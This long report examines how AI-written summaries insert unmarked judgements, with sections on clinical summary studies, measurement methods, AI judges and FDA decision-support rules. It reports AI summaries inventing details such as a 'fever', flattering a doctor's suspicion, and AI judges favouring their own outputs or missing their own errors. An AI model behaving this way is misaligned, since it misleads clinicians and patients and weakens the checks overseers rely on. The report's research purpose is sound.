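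Readers can't spot some errors without checking the full record. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, one AI summary gave "worsening control" as the reason for increasing a patient's diabetes medication. A clinician who checked the record found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and that the blood test for control hadn't been done yet. Nothing in the summary would have looked wrong, because the dose had increased and worsening control is a very common reason for that. A doctor who believed the summary might have increased the treatment again.

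A single changed word in a summary could affect a doctor's decision. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 comments from ten physicians on AI summaries of patients' charts. One summary described a "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve as "severe", the point at which doctors often consider replacing the valve. Most of the comments were positive, and the physicians complained more often about missing or confusing information than about invented information.

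The most recent hospital study followed drafts in everyday use. Stanford University (2026) piloted a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro that drafted hospital courses every night and emailed them to the doctors in charge. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, 11 physicians took part over ten weeks. The results appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026. Of 384 patients discharged, the doctors used AI text for 219, or 57%. They gave feedback on 100 drafts:

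| Problem or rating | Drafts, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Something missing | 25 |
| Something inaccurate | 20 |
| Something invented | 2 |
| No potential for harm if left unedited | 88 |
| Likely to cause moderate harm if left unedited | 1 |

The doctors' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, but there was no comparison group. The time they saved was not statistically significant.

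These doctors knew their patients, unlike the editors in New York, and the low harm ratings are encouraging. But the doctors chose which drafts to comment on, and rated 40% of those they used compared with 7% of those they didn't. If they rejected drafts for being poor, the feedback misses many of the worst ones. The counts also include only the problems doctors noticed. A draft with an omission that the doctor overlooked would be counted as good, and the omission might then have carried over into the patient's record. The study didn't check the final summaries for errors, so it can't show how many the doctors let through.

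### Links to the source

After their study, Small and colleagues worked with the software's maker to link each fact in a draft to the clinical note it came from. Subramanian and Rosner call these links a key feature for busy clinicians. They should save time, since a doctor checking a diabetes medication could go straight to the note about it. Neither paper tests whether doctors with links catch more errors, and Subramanian and Rosner warn that people are bad at staying vigilant over long periods. US guidance on medical software treats automation bias, the related tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestions, as a risk in its own right.

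The evidence on links is discouraging for the general public. Pew found that people clicked the links in Google's summaries on 1% of visits. A link helps readers who follow it but may falsely reassure the rest. Ding and colleagues found in 2025 that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones, and that people who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

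A link also has to start from something in the summary. In version B, it could take the patient to the trial report, which contains nothing about inflammation. Version E has no sentence about side effects, so there is nothing to click. Links could go in the other direction, marking the passages in the source that the summary doesn't cover, but the reader would have to open the source to see them. For reviews, Wang and colleagues suggest a warning when a summary's tone differs from the spread of customers' ratings. This would reach people who never read a review, but it needs a source with ratings.

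### Labels for inference

American intelligence agencies have long written for readers who can't see the sources. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) requires analysts' reports to distinguish between "underlying intelligence information and analysts' assumptions and judgments". When an argument depends on an assumption, analysts must also state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

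Under the rule, a summary of the back-pain trial would read something like this: "The report states that 54 of 120 people on the drug had less pain. It does not explain how the drug works. Our assessment, from other research, is that it reduces inflammation." The patient would then know which part came from the trial and could ignore the rest. The rule would also turn version F into a recommendation that readers could at least attribute to the summariser.

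There seems to be no published experiment on whether such labels help people who read AI summaries. The nearest evidence is the generics study, in which hedged wordings, most of them beginning "the study suggests that", made people apply findings less widely. This shows that readers respond to a few words about a claim's source, but not that they would separate two kinds of statement in a longer text or make better decisions.

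The rule also depends on the writer knowing which statements are inferences. An analyst usually knows, and has a supervisor who can ask. A language model would have to classify its own sentences, and any inference it added but misclassified would appear under the heading of reported fact, where readers have the least reason to doubt it. The model's labels would need an independent check against the source before anyone relied on them.

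### Confidence marks

A system can also show its confidence with a score or a phrase. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model's predictions but did not make their final decisions more accurate. First-person wording may work better. In 2024, Kim and colleagues had people answer medical questions with help from a simulated AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. They still accepted some wrong answers, and the study tested answers to questions rather than summaries.

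Such marks are useful only if the system expresses less confidence when it is wrong. Alessa and colleagues had three small models label their own confidence as high or low when they judged whether news stories were true. On stories published after its training, Llama-3-8B marked at least 98% of its answers as high confidence. It correctly judged both the true and the falsified version of a story in only 19% of pairs, while random guessing would get about 25%. Asking for the labels made the other two models more accurate, but a reader would have learned almost nothing from Llama-3-8B's labels. Stronger models may well label their confidence more accurately.

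In a summary, "high confidence" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the source clearly makes the claim or that the claim is true. Under ICD 203, analysts must not state their confidence in a judgement and the likelihood of an event in the same sentence, to avoid a similar confusion. A summary of the back-pain trial could state with complete confidence that 54 people on the drug reported less pain, and the patient would still not know how likely the drug is to work.

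There is better evidence for changing the order of the page than for any of these marks, at least for shopping. When people in Wang and colleagues' experiment read the reviews before the summary, the summary's average effect on their feelings about the product was less than half as large. Most websites put the summary at the top, where it saves the most time. A shopping site could show a few reviews first, but a hospital can't reasonably ask a doctor to read the whole record before a summary meant to replace it.

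## How to measure judgements a reader cannot see

The claim that AI summaries mislead people can mean three different things, and each needs its own kind of study:

- Prevalence is the share of summaries that contain an unmarked judgement. Researchers estimate it by examining summaries.
- Detection is how well readers can tell additions from faithful sentences. Researchers estimate it by asking readers to pick out the additions.
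- Effect is how far a summary moves readers' decisions. Researchers estimate it by comparing people who read different texts.

None of these implies another. A system might add "by reducing inflammation" to nine summaries in ten without changing any patient's choice, because the patients only cared how many people got relief. Another might leave out the side effects in one summary in a hundred and do more harm. A reader who realises that "worth trying before stronger drugs" is the system's own opinion may still agree with it and follow it. Others may be influenced by an addition without noticing it, as some shoppers seem to have been in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

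If summaries without an inserted judgement have no effect, the average effect of all a system's summaries is the share that contain a judgement multiplied by the average effect of those that do. That is why the 32-point jump in the review-summary experiment would come to only about one point across all reviews.

### What to compare a summary with

Researchers need a baseline to show that a summary has added or shifted something. The baseline can be the source, an expert's summary, or the decision people make after reading the source.

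The obvious way to find unmarked judgements is to compare the summary with its source, which by definition lacks them. This assumes that the source is worth matching, which is doubtful for an abstract with spin. The checker also needs access to the source, whether the checker is a person or an AI judge (a language model that grades text). In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), three AI judges looked for unsupported claims with and without the source. Their balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without it and 77.5% to 79.5% with it, where guessing scores 50%. Paying for a better judge did not make up for the missing source, even at ten times the price.

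Kumar and colleagues also found that a judge could catch nearly as many errors with only the tenth or so of the source closest to the claims under test as with the whole source. That shortcut would probably fail on version E of the back-pain summary, because the report's sentence about side effects isn't close to anything in the summary.

An expert's summary is an imperfect baseline because the expert may have chosen badly, and a difference from it is not always a fault. Two experts can write different summaries that are both good, and the BBC journalists in Maynez and colleagues' study often added details of their own. An expert's summary can also make an AI judge worse. Kumar and colleagues measured a judge's precision, the share of its complaints that point to a real error. Giving the judge the news article raised its precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that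 gain. The judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer. Expert summaries are probably more useful for finding out how often people make the same kinds of addition than as an answer key.

The third baseline is what people decide after reading the source. Using it means assuming that they understood the source and that a summary should lead to the same decisions. But patients may misread a long trial report, and a clear summary might help them choose better. The study would then count an improvement as a distortion. A third group could read a plain summary, such as version A, to separate the effect of the additions from the effect of a shorter text, but someone would have to write that summary, which would raise the same problems as the expert baseline.

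One objection is that no neutral summary exists, so there is nothing to measure a slant from. In *LLJ Cards*, a guide to using AI judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) say, as Sparck Jones did, that a summary's usefulness depends on its reader and purpose. They add that measurement involves value judgements at every stage, and ask people who set criteria to state whose values those criteria reflect.

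Comparing a summary with its source doesn't answer the objection, because someone still has to decide which of the source's facts matter. Using an expert's summary as the baseline only replaces one person's choice with another's. The decision baseline comes closest to an answer, because researchers only have to check whether two groups make the same choice and don't have to describe a neutral summary. They still have to pick the readers and the decision, and they treat the source's emphasis as the standard. They therefore measure a summary's departure from the source for one kind of reader making one decision. That is enough for studying unmarked judgements, because a patient who asks for a summary of a trial report expects the report's content, not a neutral view of the drug. Rickman's gender swap also avoids the objection, but only for slants tied to gender.

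### A worked study of decisions and detection

The numbers in this study are invented. Researchers recruit 400 people with back pain. A random half read the trial report, and the rest read an AI summary that contains several additions. Everyone then says whether they would take the drug. Of the 200 who read the report, 80 (40%) say yes, compared with 104 (52%) of the 200 who read the summary. The effect of reading the summary instead of the report is the difference, 12 percentage points.

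Another 400 people would give a slightly different answer, so the researchers work out how much the difference could vary by chance. Its standard error is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 200) ≈ 0.049.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or just under 10 points, either way, so it runs from about 2 to 22 points. The summary probably pushed people towards the drug, but the effect could be trivial or very large. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many people.

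After the decision, so that the task can't influence it, the researchers ask the summary's readers to mark any sentences they think the system added. The readers mark 30% of the real additions. That sounds like a partial success until one learns that they also mark 20% of the faithful sentences. People who marked sentences at random would mark the same share of both, so the measure has to take account of false alarms. The standard one is d-prime:

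d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.20) ≈ −0.52 − (−0.84) = 0.32,

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it. A d′ of 0 means guessing. At 0.32, a reader shown one addition and one faithful sentence side by side would pick out the addition about 59% of the time. At a d′ of 1 it would be 76%.

Using d′ also keeps the researchers from mistaking a greater tendency to mark sentences for a better ability to spot additions. A more suspicious group that marked 60% of the additions and 48% of the faithful sentences would have caught twice as many additions, but its d′ would be about 0.30, no better than before.

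Even this low score probably overstates how often readers notice additions in ordinary use, when nobody has told them to look. The task also can't measure whether they notice omissions, since version E has no extra sentence to mark. Researchers would have to ask readers what was missing, and include complete summaries to see how often they wrongly suspected an omission.

### Shifts that cancel out

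The 12 points are a net figure. The summary could have persuaded 12% of people to take the drug and put nobody off, or persuaded 52% and put off 40%. The share of people whose decision depended on the text could be anything from 12% to 92%. The study can't narrow this range because each person read only one text. Giving everyone both texts wouldn't solve the problem, since they would already know the first when they read the second. The researchers can look for opposite shifts in groups they name in advance, such as people in severe pain and people who have had bad side effects before.

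Shifts can also cancel out across summaries. In Peters and Chin-Yee's counts for the four older models, 49 changes produced a net loss of only 11 recommendations. A system that oversold half of all drugs and undersold the other half could mislead every patient and still have an average effect of zero.

Reporting each direction separately solves this for counts. For decisions, researchers could test many summaries and average the size of the shifts, ignoring direction. But chance would inflate that average, and the researchers would have to allow for this. With 200 readers in each group, even a summary that had no effect would show a gap of about 4 points on average.

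### Correcting an AI judge's count

The experiment used one summary. To estimate how common unmarked judgements are, the researchers take 1,000 summaries by the same system and have an AI judge flag those that contain one. It flags 120, or 12%.

That is not yet the prevalence, because the judge makes mistakes in both directions. To find out how many, the researchers run it on summaries that people have already labelled. It catches 80% of those with an unmarked judgement and clears 95% of the clean ones, so it wrongly flags 5% of clean summaries. If θ is the true prevalence, the share it flags should be

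0.80 × θ + 0.05 × (1 − θ) = 0.05 + 0.75 × θ.

Setting this equal to 0.12 gives θ = (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.75 ≈ 0.093, so about 93 of the 1,000 summaries contain an unmarked judgement. The judge flags 75 of these and 45 of the 907 without one, so more than a third of its flags are false alarms.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and showed that a raw count is too high when what is being counted is rare and too low when it is common. For the judge in this study, the raw count switches from too high to too low at a true prevalence of 20%. Pastorino and Moosavi's correction for news framing used the chance that each label was right, which depends on how common framing is. The correction here uses error rates, which need not change with prevalence.

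Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty. If the researchers measured the judge's error rates on 100 summaries with an unmarked judgement and 100 clean ones without, the interval around 9% would run from roughly 3% to 15%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. If the judge cleared 90% of clean summaries instead of 95%, the same 12% would be corrected to less than 3%. Testing the judge on a larger share of clean summaries would therefore be better. Under Lee and colleagues' rule, about 157 of the 200 summaries would be clean and 43 would contain an unmarked judgement, which would narrow the interval to between 4% and 14%.

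The researchers could also leave out the AI judge. If people labelled 200 summaries chosen at random and found the same 9%, the interval would be about 5% to 13%, narrower than either of those intervals. With the same number of human labels, using the AI judge therefore makes the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, though a judge on an easier benchmark did better than human labelling alone. AI judges are most likely to help when they are very accurate and the true rate is near 50%.

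The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the summaries it counts as on those people labelled. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example from biology questions where this assumption fails badly. One model was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another, but the corrected estimate put it 33 points behind when error rates were measured on only one of the two models. The judge was much worse at grading one model's answers than the other's, and the formula magnifies such mismatches when a judge is weak. Dividing by 0.75, as in the worked study, enlarges an error by a third, while dividing by 0.1 enlarges it tenfold. Researchers comparing two systems' summaries should therefore have people label some from each.

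*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a related problem in measuring how often people see harmful posts. If the judge makes more mistakes on widely seen posts, error rates from an ordinary sample will give the wrong correction. A study of how many readers encounter an unmarked judgement would have the same problem, since a few news summaries may reach millions of people while most summaries reach one.

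### How far AI judges agree with people

The 80% and 95% in the worked study are generous. In Min and colleagues' tests on English summaries, four AI judges' faithfulness scores correlated with people's at 0.55 to 0.67. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared small models' ratings with people's on seven collections of summaries. The correlation reached 0.76 for fluency on news summaries but was negligible for accuracy on some long documents. An unmarked judgement is usually fluent, so an AI judge that rates fluency well may still miss it.

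Agreement with human labels can also be misleading if the annotators had help from AI. Min and colleagues had two specialists recheck an earlier benchmark in which annotators had seen an AI model's verdict on each sentence. Of the human labels that were wrong, 95% matched the AI's verdict. A judge tested against such labels would score higher for repeating another model's mistakes. In Min and colleagues' own benchmark, where annotators saw arguments for and against each sentence, the human labels had a balanced accuracy of 93%, compared with 80% in the earlier one.

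Telling a judge who wrote a text can also affect its verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models choose the better of two summaries. They falsely labelled one summary as coming from a language model and the other as coming from older software. When they revealed the true labels, the judges changed 75% to 85% of their verdicts. The rate fell to between 5% and 22% when the judges had to write down their evidence, with quotations, before scoring. In most of the experiments the two summaries were paraphrases of the same text, so the judges had little except the labels to go on, and the figures probably exaggerate how often a label would outweigh a real difference in quality.

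Stronger models are also sensitive to labels. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rated sets of story ideas that models had picked from a fixed list. The same set scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was credited to another language model. All ten judges showed this bias. Researchers can avoid it by hiding who wrote each summary.

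### Bias towards similar models

Hiding the author may not prevent bias if AI judges prefer text that resembles their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising American doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria made almost no difference, and revealing the names reduced the average gap by only 0.09 places.

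The size of the bias depends on how one measures it. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 94% of its rivals', but scored them 0.75 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 5, than outside judges did. The physicians' review is incomplete, so it isn't clear whether the models overrated their own answers or the outside judges underrated them. The study also tested answers to questions, not summaries.

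Some researchers doubt that self-preference is a real bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge that has trouble telling good answers from bad will sometimes pick its own bad answer by mistake. The fair test is whether the judge picks its own bad answer more often than an equally bad one from another model. According to Chae and colleagues, such mistakes accounted for almost 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

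Chae and colleagues' results without labels support the doubters. The ten judges scored their own sets of story ideas anywhere from 0.90 points lower to 1.09 points higher than other models' sets. The average difference, +0.18, is another net figure in which large gaps in both directions mostly cancel out. The overall preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge, and dropped two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

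The two experiments may be compatible. Ansari and colleagues' judges read whole answers and could respond to a familiar style, whereas the story ideas came from a fixed list and had no style to recognise. The sets of ideas did reflect each model's taste, since about half the time a simple program could tell which of the ten models had chosen a set, but the judges didn't favour their own taste. This is mildly reassuring for summaries, because much of summarising is choosing what to include. However, picking story ideas is very different from deciding whether a side effect matters.

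Language models can favour their own outputs even when they judge by strict criteria. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), judges checked outputs against requirements that a program could verify. When an output failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if it was their own. Using a panel of judges reduced this bias but did not eliminate it.

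A panel works best if its members make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.84 between a judge's scores for other models and how similar those models were to the judge. The link remained after allowing for accuracy. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), one cause is that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors across companies and even across two kinds of judge. If judges from three companies all clear a summary, that is therefore weaker evidence than three independent opinions.

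### Whether a judge can catch its own kind of judgement

Suppose a model writes version B of the back-pain summary, with the phrase "by reducing inflammation", and then judges it. The model may well treat the phrase as true, but it can still catch the addition if the researchers supply the trial report and ask whether the phrase is supported there. It then only has to search the report, which contains nothing about inflammation. If they ask whether the summary is accurate, the model will probably pass it.

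It also helps to present the summary as someone else's work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether models corrected errors in their own output as readily as the same errors in outside text. They corrected their own less readily, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, but inserting a word that signals a correction reduced it by 89%. The models were evidently able to correct many of these errors but didn't do so without that cue. Presenting the summary as outside text in a new session may have a similar benefit, although the study's errors were ones that the models could recognise as errors.

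Version E is harder because the judge has to decide whether the missing sentence mattered. If a model left out the side effects because it gave them little weight, it may give them little weight again as a judge. Similarly, in Version C, a model that turns "reported less pain after 12 weeks" into "relieves chronic back pain" may well accept that the second follows from the first. Human experts can share these habits.

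For omissions, a person can list the key facts so that the judge doesn't have to choose them. For additions, researchers could take faithful summaries and insert additions written by people, by other models and by the judge's own model. If the judge caught a smaller share of its own model's additions, the difference would measure its blind spot. Nobody seems to have published such a test for summaries.

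The result could substantially change the estimate in the worked study. Suppose the judge caught 80% of the additions written by people but only 50% of those written by its own model, which had also written the 1,000 summaries. The corrected prevalence would be (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.45, or about 16%. Researchers who had tested the judge only on additions written by people would report 9%.

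## Medical device rules and software that summarises

Regulators decide whether a summarising tool is a medical device mainly by looking at what its maker intends it to be used for. American law calls this the intended use, and European law calls it the intended purpose. If one company sells a summariser to save doctors typing and another sells the same program to help them find missed diagnoses, the two companies can have very different legal duties. In the United States, the maker of a medical device may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it.

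### How a regulator infers intended use

The American rule, 21 CFR 801.4, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. According to eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, which reproduces the rule, the FDA can infer that intent from three kinds of evidence:

- what the firm and its representatives say, on labels, in advertisements or aloud
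- how they designed the product
- the circumstances in which they distribute it.

A firm's private aims therefore matter less than the evidence it leaves. Suppose a firm labels its product "for administrative summaries only", but every summary ends with the heading "Likely diagnosis". That heading is evidence of a medical use despite the label. The FDA added the words "design or composition" to the rule in 2021, but Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (2021) quotes the agency's explanation that the words reflected its existing policy.

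The FDA can also consider a firm's knowledge that customers use its product for a purpose that its labels and advertising don't mention. But if the agency has already authorised a device or exempted it from premarket notification, it can't conclude that the firm intends a new use solely because the firm knows that health professionals use the device that way. As worded, this limit doesn't cover a summariser that has only ever been sold as office software.

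Intended use can change after a product goes on sale. A distributor who intends a different use from the maker's has to supply labelling for that use. If a reseller offers a note-taking program to clinics as a diagnostic aid, the reseller can't rely on the maker's narrower label.

### The FDA's four criteria

In 2016, Congress removed some software for health professionals from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency reads that exemption. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations to help them decide about care. It escapes the device rules if it meets all four of these criteria:

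1. It does not take in or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as heart traces and continuous glucose readings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results, or published studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
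4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software when deciding about a patient.

The third criterion makes giving recommendations a condition of exemption from regulation, which can seem backwards. Congress wrote the exemption for tools that advise a professional who still makes the decision. Software that recommends nothing can fall outside regulation only on other grounds, such as having no medical purpose.

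The FDA lists "patient data reports and summaries (e.g., discharge papers)" among the functions that meet the third criterion, so it accepts that a summary can support a recommendation. In a footnote, however, it says that software that only displays or prints medical information is not decision support. A program that shows a patient's last five blood pressure readings only displays information, whereas a language model that reads forty notes and writes one paragraph also selects and rewords it.

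The guidance doesn't settle how much more is enough. Both of its examples of summaries involve suggested actions rather than just a plain account of a patient's stay. One program recommends assessments before a patient goes home, such as a pain assessment. The other gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up for a clinician preparing discharge papers. The law firm note *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (Covington, 2026) adds that the agency has previously treated some help with clinical documentation as administrative. Administrative software doesn't have to meet the four criteria, so its maker has no duty under them to let a clinician check where a summary came from.

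### A radiologist's findings, summarised

In one of the FDA's examples, a radiologist records the clinical findings from an image. Software turns those findings into a proposed summary for the patient's report and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. A health professional should then review, revise and finalise the text. For instance, if the radiologist recorded a small nodule in the lung, the software might add that a guideline calls for another scan in six months.

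| What the software does | The FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Summarises the written findings and adds a guideline-based recommendation for a professional to review | It does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Does the same, but also analyses the image to produce findings or measurements | A device, and a focus of oversight |
| Does the same as in the first row, but bases the recommendation on information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources | A device, and a focus of oversight |

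In the second row, the software fails the first criterion because it analyses a medical image. It now measures the nodule, so a radiologist who checks the summary is checking the software's measurement as well as a restatement of their own words.

The third row could catch many language models. The agency's accepted sources include peer-reviewed studies, clinical guidelines and medical textbooks. A model might take "another scan in six months" from a guideline that the maker supplied or from patterns it learned in pre-training, and the sentence would look the same. A maker can show where the recommendation came from if it supplies the guideline and has the software cite the relevant passage, but probably can't if it relies on the model's general knowledge. This is an inference from the example, since the FDA mentions "AI/ML techniques" only once, as a kind of method that makers might have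 to describe. Covington notes that the guidance does not directly address how AI products could meet the criteria.

### When the software recommends only one thing

The FDA would still regard the software in the first row as a device, because a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" fails the third criterion. Under its 2022 guidance, software had to offer a list of options, which developers found hard to do when only one made clinical sense. The FDA now says it will use "enforcement discretion", meaning it will not enforce the rules, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria.

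Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), another law firm's note, calls this a significant departure that allows software giving a single recommendation to be "non-device". Covington notes, more precisely, that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the law. The maker is therefore relying on a policy that the agency could withdraw without Congress acting.

In one example, the software places patients with chronic low back pain on a single recommended path, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon, for a professional to review. The policy doesn't cover similar software for acute back pain after an injury, because those patients may need treatment immediately.

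As Covington complains, the guidance has no method for deciding when only one option is appropriate. The closest it comes is an example in which software may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". This leaves room for an unmarked judgement, because a single recommendation, unlike a list of options, implies that nothing else was worth mentioning. If that is wrong, the clinician may see no sign that an option is missing, much as a reader of version E of the back-pain summary sees no sign of the side effects.

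### Letting the clinician check

The fourth criterion does most to expose judgements a clinician would not otherwise see. The FDA recommends that makers state who should use the software and for which patients, identify the information it uses, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested it. The output should also show any gaps, such as missing test results. Makers can meet the criterion in other ways, as long as the clinician can review the basis for a recommendation.

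In the agency's examples, software that bases its recommendations on published research must give the user detailed information. One program, which ranks cancer drugs for a patient, passes because it identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study (including the number of patients and the comparison group), and includes the warnings from each drug's label. A similar program for depression fails because it doesn't make the full reports available, identify the studies that best match the patient or include the warnings.

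By that standard, version C ("The drug relieves chronic back pain") would be a poor basis for a recommendation, because it omits the number of patients and the placebo group. Version E omits the harms. But the criterion applies to recommendations, so a maker that offers version E simply as a summary of a trial can argue that there is no recommendation whose basis a doctor needs to review.

The agency also wants recommendations to be based on inputs that don't leave out material information. It counts patients' discharge summaries as suitable medical information for software to use. An AI-written discharge summary could therefore become the input to another program, which could not recover a diagnosis the summary had left out.

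Being able to review something is also different from reviewing it, as the doctors who missed planted errors in AI drafts showed.

### Automation bias and urgent decisions

According to the FDA, automation bias (over-reliance on software) can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. An omission in a summary is more likely to cause the second error. The FDA considers the bias worse in emergencies, when clinicians have too little time to look at other information, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion.

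This can change the status of software that uses the same kind of text. A program that summarises a radiologist's written findings for a routine report can benefit from the enforcement policy, but one that uses such findings to decide whether a stroke patient should go to a specialist centre is a device. Similarly, the policy covers software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or other cardiovascular event, but not software that predicts it over the next 24 hours. The agency doesn't define "time-critical" more generally.

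Lawyers have described this part of the guidance in conflicting ways. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reported that the FDA had removed its discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions, and concluded that more software could now escape regulation. The FDA removed that discussion only from the third criterion. The text of 29 January covers both subjects under the fourth, and software must meet all four criteria to escape regulation. Cooley correctly reported that automation bias had moved, and Covington found that the overall approach to urgent decisions had not changed. Both were describing the 6 January version, but the 29 January version only deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

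Cooley also objects that the agency's only citation for automation bias is a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. That is weak support for a rule about modern medical software, but the planted-error experiment supports the concern with more recent evidence.

### Recommendations to patients

The exemption covers only software for health professionals. The FDA states that functions which support or provide recommendations to patients or caregivers meet the definition of a device. Version F, "The drug is worth trying before stronger drugs", would be a device function in an app whose maker intended it to guide patients. In a tool for doctors, the same sentence could be exempt if the doctors could review its basis. They couldn't review it from the trial report alone, because the report doesn't compare the drug with stronger drugs.

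The definition of a device is strict, but it is unclear how much the agency will enforce it. Under separate policies, the agency chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk software that counts as a device. Early drafts of the decision support guidance proposed similar leniency for some tools used by patients, but according to Covington, neither the 2022 nor the 2026 version included it.

It is also unclear whether a plain summary for a patient "supports" a recommendation. If the list of functions under the third criterion applied to patients too, a readable version of someone's discharge papers could be a device function. The FDA doesn't draw that conclusion, and all its examples of summaries come with suggested actions. Still, a patient may see little difference between a summary that suggests an action and one that makes the action look sensible.

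### The case that summaries escape oversight

In January 2024, Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI summaries can sway doctors without falling under the FDA's rules. They reasoned that a record has no single correct summary, and that differences in "length, organization, and tone could all nudge clinician interpretations and subsequent decisions" (quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, 2024).

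They illustrated this with ChatGPT-4 and a small sample of clinical documents with the patients' identities removed. EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* describes three problems:

- The same prompt and the same discharge documents produced summaries that listed different conditions and emphasised different parts of the patient's history.
- Summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions changed in clinically meaningful ways depending on whether the prompt mentioned concern about a heart attack or about pneumonia.
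- A chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the summary added "fever". Together the three symptoms suggest pneumonia, so one invented word could lead a doctor to that diagnosis.

The added fever is the kind of circumstantial inference that Ferracane and colleagues found in summaries of conversations. Fever often accompanies the other two symptoms, so the addition is plausible and a doctor is unlikely to question it.

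The second problem is harder to judge. *Say hello to sycophantic summaries and AI hallucinations* (McDonald, 2024) quotes Goodman, Yi and Morgan, who worry that a "sycophantic" summary would emphasise facts that fit what the doctor already suspects. The doctor would then take the summary as support for a suspicion that had shaped it. But a doctor who suspects a heart attack may reasonably want the patient's heart history first. Whether tailoring helps or harms depends largely on whether the summary keeps the evidence against the suspicion. The examples show what can happen, but not how often it does or whether it changes doctors' decisions.

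Goodman, Yi and Morgan argued that the FDA's 2022 guidance, published two months before ChatGPT's release, was an unintentional "roadmap" for avoiding regulation. Summarising models produce general language rather than specific predictions or numerical estimates of disease, so they would not clearly count as devices. The three asked for clinical testing before summarisers became widely available, and for standards that go beyond accuracy, including stress tests for sycophancy and for small but important errors. They also wanted the FDA to make clear that some requests turn a summariser into a device, such as "summarize my patient's history relevant to the risk of heart failure". To answer that request, the model has to decide what raises the risk.

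The 2026 guidance partly addresses this. If the software makes a recommendation, the fourth criterion should let the doctor trace the recommendation's basis back to the X-ray report and find that the report doesn't mention fever. The FDA also recommends that makers describe their validation studies, but it sets no standard for summaries and no test for sycophancy.

The agency has moved in the other direction on the heart-failure request, although it doesn't discuss the request itself. It now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular risk from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, if the other criteria are met. That software goes further than the summary in the request because it makes a prediction, so a summariser that only collected the relevant history would have an even stronger case for the same treatment.

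Traceable sources don't solve the problem of emphasis either. In a summary written for a doctor who suspects pneumonia, every fact could be correct and link to the record, while the facts that suggest a heart problem come last or are left out. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research more than ever*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) responded to the new guidance by arguing that explainable and traceable outputs aren't enough. They want studies of how much information AI should give a doctor, when, and in what form, such as bullet points or short paragraphs. The FDA advises makers to avoid information overload by putting the most decision-relevant information first, but choosing that information takes judgement, which can itself sway the doctor's decision.

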